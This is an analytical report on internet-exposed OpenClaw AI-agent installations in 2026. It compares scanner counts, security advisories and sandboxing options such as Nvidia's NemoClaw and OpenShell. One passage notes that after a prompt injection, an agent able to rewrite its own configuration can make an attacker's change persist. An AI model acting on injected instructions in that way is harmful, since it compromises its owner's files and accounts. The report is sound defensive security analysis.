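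CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a blogger's search of Censys's data for the period after the launch. Pogorelec's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) report Censys's own later figures.

| Date (2026) | Exposed OpenClaw installations | Who counted and how | Source |
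|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys; control panels | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys; titles of control-panel pages | Censys |
| 3 February | more than 17,500 | Hunt.io; control interfaces | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| 27 January to 8 February | more than 30,000 | Bitsight; every distinct installation found in daily scans of the default port | Cruz |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard; installations on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
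| 12 February | more than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu |
| 31 March | 63,070 | A blogger, using Censys's data; four ports, recent scans only | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys; control panels | Pogorelec |
| July | more than 54,000 | Censys; control panels | Sabin |

Censys's figures are the best guide to the trend because they come from one scanner. The count roughly quadrupled between the end of January and 7 April, three weeks after NemoClaw's launch, then fell by about 37% by July, to two and a half times the January figure. The January figure is probably a little low, because Censys searched only for the project's two earlier names, and Cruz had found the first machines with the name OpenClaw a day earlier.

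CyberDesserts dated the fall much earlier. The blog compared SecurityScorecard's February count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 on 31 March, and attributed the drop of about 53% to patches, firewall changes and safer settings. But the two counts came from different scanners. Censys's count a week later was also a third higher than the blog's, although both used Censys's data, probably because the blog's search was narrower. The February and March counts therefore cannot establish that exposure halved around the time of the launch.

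SecurityScorecard's February figures are also hard to interpret. Its count more than tripled within days, which Constantinescu took as a sign that OpenClaw was spreading at an alarming rate. Some of the increase must have been real, since OpenClaw was quickly becoming popular. But the scanner may also have started to recognize more versions, or kept machines in the total after they went offline. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* links to a dashboard updated every 15 minutes, so two reporters could correctly publish different totals on the same day.

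Two much larger figures don't belong in the trend. In a VentureBeat interview relayed by Claw Times, Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network security company, looked up OpenClaw on Censys in late March and reported almost half a million results, up from 230,000 a week before. Censys's own figure for early April was 85,478, and in July it counted only 267,915 machines for 44 AI products combined. Maor's search probably matched much more than OpenClaw control panels. The other figure, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which also promotes a hosting service as the solution.

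In January, Censys found that most of the exposed panels still required an access token, so being able to reach a panel did not always mean being able to use it. This protection could be weak, because Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a one-letter token or password. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it identified to earlier breach activity, but this link does not establish that the breaches happened through OpenClaw.

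### Why NemoClaw cannot take credit for the fall

In a webcast about industrial control systems, Censys researcher Emily Austin said, "It's hard to make causal statements with our visibility," because a scan shows only whether a system is online. The same limit applies to scans for OpenClaw, and several explanations for the fall after April do not involve NemoClaw.

Public interest in OpenClaw had faded by the end of August, so some owners had probably shut down their agents or let a rented server lapse by July. Others may have closed the port after reading the warnings, or moved the panel behind a private network or a tunnel service such as Cloudflare's. Closing the port or moving the panel does not change which files and accounts the agent can access.

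A few hosting companies could also have changed the total. On 31 March, about half of the machines that CyberDesserts found were on three Chinese clouds, Tencent (14,000), Alibaba (about 12,000) and Baidu (5,400). If Tencent had blocked the port by default, the worldwide count would have dropped by more than a fifth even if no owner had changed anything, but there is no evidence that it did so. China's restrictions of 11 March are a less likely cause, because they covered government bodies and state-run companies, while most of these machines seem to have belonged to developers and start-ups.

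Exposure is also a poor measure of whether an agent is sandboxed. An agent in a well-built container appears in a scan if its owner makes the control panel public, while an agent with full access to a family laptop normally doesn't appear, because the home router blocks outside connections. Moving from a private OpenClaw installation to NemoClaw would not have changed the count of exposed agents.

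NemoClaw could have lowered the count of exposed installations only if their owners switched to it and kept the new dashboard private. About 31,000 owners would have had to do this to account for the whole fall from April to July, more than the number of people who had starred NemoClaw on GitHub. Stars do not measure use, but no other evidence suggests a migration of that size. The rise before April is equally weak evidence against NemoClaw, which was then a few weeks old and carried a warning that it was unfinished.

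Censys's count of machines running exposed AI software of any kind rose by 63%, or about 104,000, between October 2025 and July 2026. OpenClaw, which did not exist in October, may account for as much as half of that increase. Small changes in these totals mean little, since a preview of the same annual report (Censys, 2026) gave a total of more than 294,000, about a tenth higher than the final figure.

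### OpenClaw's own defaults and sandbox options

OpenClaw already had sandbox options in January, but isolation was not central to its design. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as it stood in February, describes a gateway that runs directly on the user's computer with broad powers there.

The clearest change to a stricter default came before NemoClaw. At the end of January, the first release under the name OpenClaw removed a setting that let owners run the gateway without authentication. From then on, the gateway required a token, a password, or an identity confirmed by the private-network service Tailscale. The change did not reach everyone, since Cruz found that the number of exposed machines running the older Moltbot version was still growing in early February.

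Outside researchers were also reporting faults in large numbers. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), people filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, in three waves:

| Period | New advisories |
|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73, from a coordinated audit |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 |
| March to 15 April | 247 |

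Almost half of them therefore predate March. The second wave arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first. A high count partly reflects how hard people were searching, and the study links the third wave to a more mature reporting process and a wider group of researchers. Even so, the dates show that OpenClaw's security work was well under way before Nvidia offered NemoClaw.

That work did not remove the risk. In May, Cyera, the data-security company that later agreed to buy Oasis Security, disclosed four more flaws in OpenClaw. Owners who had installed every earlier fix still needed another update. Each new flaw puts more at risk if the agent has access to a whole computer than if it runs in a sandbox.

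There is less evidence about later versions. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a short summary of a blog post, reports that OpenClaw 2.0 and OpenClaw Enterprise replaced uncontained execution on the host with Docker and Podman containers. If that is accurate, it is the largest change of the year in how OpenClaw runs. The summary is reasonable evidence of the developers' direction, but it is poor evidence of what most users have, because it does not distinguish between the two products, explain what happens in an ordinary home installation, or say how many people had upgraded.

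Users can also run OpenClaw in OpenShell without NemoClaw, because OpenShell has a ready-made community sandbox for it. In June, Nvidia compared the two arrangements. Both isolate the agent, and NemoClaw adds these things:

| Area | What NemoClaw adds to the community sandbox |
|---|---|
| Setup | A guided wizard that checks account keys, and automatic configuration of model providers |
| Chat apps | Automatic connection of Telegram, Slack and Discord |
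| Sandbox contents | No compilers or network-probing tools, and a limit on the number of processes |
| Keys | A filter that keeps sensitive environment variables on the host out of the sandbox |
| Updates | Versioned blueprints that NemoClaw checks against a digital fingerprint |
| Existing data | A procedure for moving an agent's saved state |
| Files | A read-only home folder, an unchangeable OpenClaw configuration folder and a few places where the agent can write |

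About half of these additions are conveniences. An experienced administrator could reproduce most of the rest by hand, though few people would want to maintain the result. The last row no longer matches Nvidia's later documentation, which by October had the agent writing in its home folder and which treats the configuration folder as writable by default. Nvidia may have loosened the layout because the stricter one broke too much, or the June description may already have been out of date. Either way, the two arrangements had become more alike on one of the points that matters most after a prompt injection, because an agent that can rewrite its own configuration can make an attacker's change last.

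### Containers, spare computers and smaller agents

People who worried about OpenClaw's access had several other choices, and many had made them before NemoClaw was available.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What usually remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Files on the computer that the owner has not shared | Connected accounts; the agent can normally contact any website |
| Virtual machine | The main operating system and its files | Connected accounts, and often other devices on the home network |
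| Separate computer | Everything stored on the main computer | Connected accounts, and often the home network |
| Rented cloud server | The home computer and home network | Connected accounts, and the control panel if it is public |
| NemoClaw | Files outside the sandbox, and addresses the owner has not approved | Approved services and accounts |

The accounts appear in every row, which is the problem critics raised on Hacker News. Only NemoClaw restricts the agent's outside connections by default, but an administrator can add similar rules to any of the others.

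Nobody has published how many people use each method. Cruz lists old laptops, Raspberry Pi boards, cloud servers for about $5 a month, and the Mac mini, which many people in the OpenClaw community seemed to have bought for the purpose. Hunt.io found 98.6% of its exposed installations on cloud or hosting networks, but that figure cannot be applied to all users because a cloud server has a public address from the start, while a Mac mini at home is usually behind a router and so left out of the sample.

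A separate machine isolates an agent only if the owner keeps other software and data off it. CyberDesserts found database software running alongside OpenClaw on thousands of the exposed machines, and one OpenClaw installation on a home storage device in Malaysia. The databases may have been empty test copies, but some owners had evidently added OpenClaw to a server already used for something else.

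Other users switched to a smaller agent. NanoClaw, which runs in containers, has more GitHub stars than NemoClaw, and ClawBeat also names Nanobot and Hermes Agent as alternatives. In August, *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 50 projects derived from OpenClaw and found that their changes were concentrated in security, how the agent executes tasks and where it runs. Developers in dozens of separate projects were thus working on the same weaknesses as Nvidia. The study also found that none of the eight agent platforms it compared in detail combined "local-first deployment with enterprise-grade security", the gap Nvidia had launched NemoClaw to fill five months earlier.

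Hosted services require no installation. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent have built similar background agents into their consumer products, which gave everyday developers less reason to run OpenClaw themselves. The provider handles much of the isolation, and the user has to trust it with the data and the agent.

Nvidia also offers hosting with and without the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws* has a free cloud trial of NemoClaw and a trial of standard OpenClaw for people who want it "without the security layer". Nvidia calls the second option the fastest way to get started. Using a cloud machine with nothing else on it reduces the risk by keeping the agent away from the user's own computer, but a newcomer who connects a real mailbox to that machine has no network policy between the agent and the internet. The same page links to a guide for running OpenClaw with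 WhatsApp on one of Nvidia's small Jetson computers, and the page's description of the guide does not mention NemoClaw.

### From OpenClaw to three harnesses

NemoClaw has become less dependent on OpenClaw. It supported only OpenClaw at its launch on 16 March, and LangChain introduced a version for its Deep Agents harness on 8 July. By 30 October, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) listed Hermes Agent as the third supported harness. Each version combines the harness with Nvidia's models, OpenShell's access rules and NeMo Relay, a tool for monitoring what the agent does.

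Nvidia's product page describes Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, as "self-improving", meaning that it keeps a memory and saves successful methods as skills it can reuse. An agent that writes its own instructions may save bad ones, which could make a sandbox more valuable. OpenShell would still limit what the agent could access when it followed those instructions.

Little has changed technically for the user. The same script installs OpenClaw by default, or Hermes or LangChain if the user changes a short setting. Nvidia's description of NemoClaw has changed more. In March Nvidia described it as a stack for OpenClaw, but the product page now calls it "a collection of open blueprints" for specialized agents and lists OpenClaw third among the options.

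This helps Nvidia if OpenClaw's popularity keeps fading, and it suits companies that banned OpenClaw by name but still want agents. It also makes NemoClaw's figures a weaker guide to OpenClaw, because a developer who installs NemoClaw to run LangChain's coding agent adopts a sandbox without changing how anyone runs OpenClaw. Nvidia has not dropped OpenClaw, however. In October, *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus* (Liang, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang had again endorsed OpenClaw, this time as a foundation for robotics, while Nvidia stressed sandboxes, permissions, monitoring and hardware controls.

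### Whether Nvidia led or followed

The argument that NemoClaw made sandboxes a normal expectation rests mainly on Nvidia's influence. Nvidia released a free runtime that Red Hat, ServiceNow and LangChain built on, and it helped develop OpenClaw Enterprise. On 31 March, about two weeks after the launch, CyberDesserts treated NemoClaw as the industry's admission that patching flaws one at a time would not fix an agent with too much access. A small open-source project could have made the same point, but with much less effect on corporate buyers.

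The chronology suggests that Nvidia was responding to a demand others had noticed first. NanoClaw was running agents in containers about six weeks before NemoClaw appeared. OpenClaw had sandbox options and had made authentication compulsory by the end of January, and some of the programmers who commented on Nvidia's launch already kept their agents in virtual machines or on spare computers. The February bans at Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had also shown that companies would not accept OpenClaw's original setup.

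Nvidia probably sped up one part of the trend, putting the rules in a separate program that the agent cannot edit. Most earlier methods isolated the agent's files but left its internet connections open, whereas OpenShell controls both and can be used with any harness. The best evidence of this influence is that companies with no particular attachment to OpenClaw use OpenShell, though this shows only what suppliers are building and not how many agents now run that way.

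The claim of a "normal expectation" is harder to support. In July, more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels were still open to the internet, although the project had advised against this since January. Newcomers to Nvidia's own resource page can still choose the version without the sandbox.
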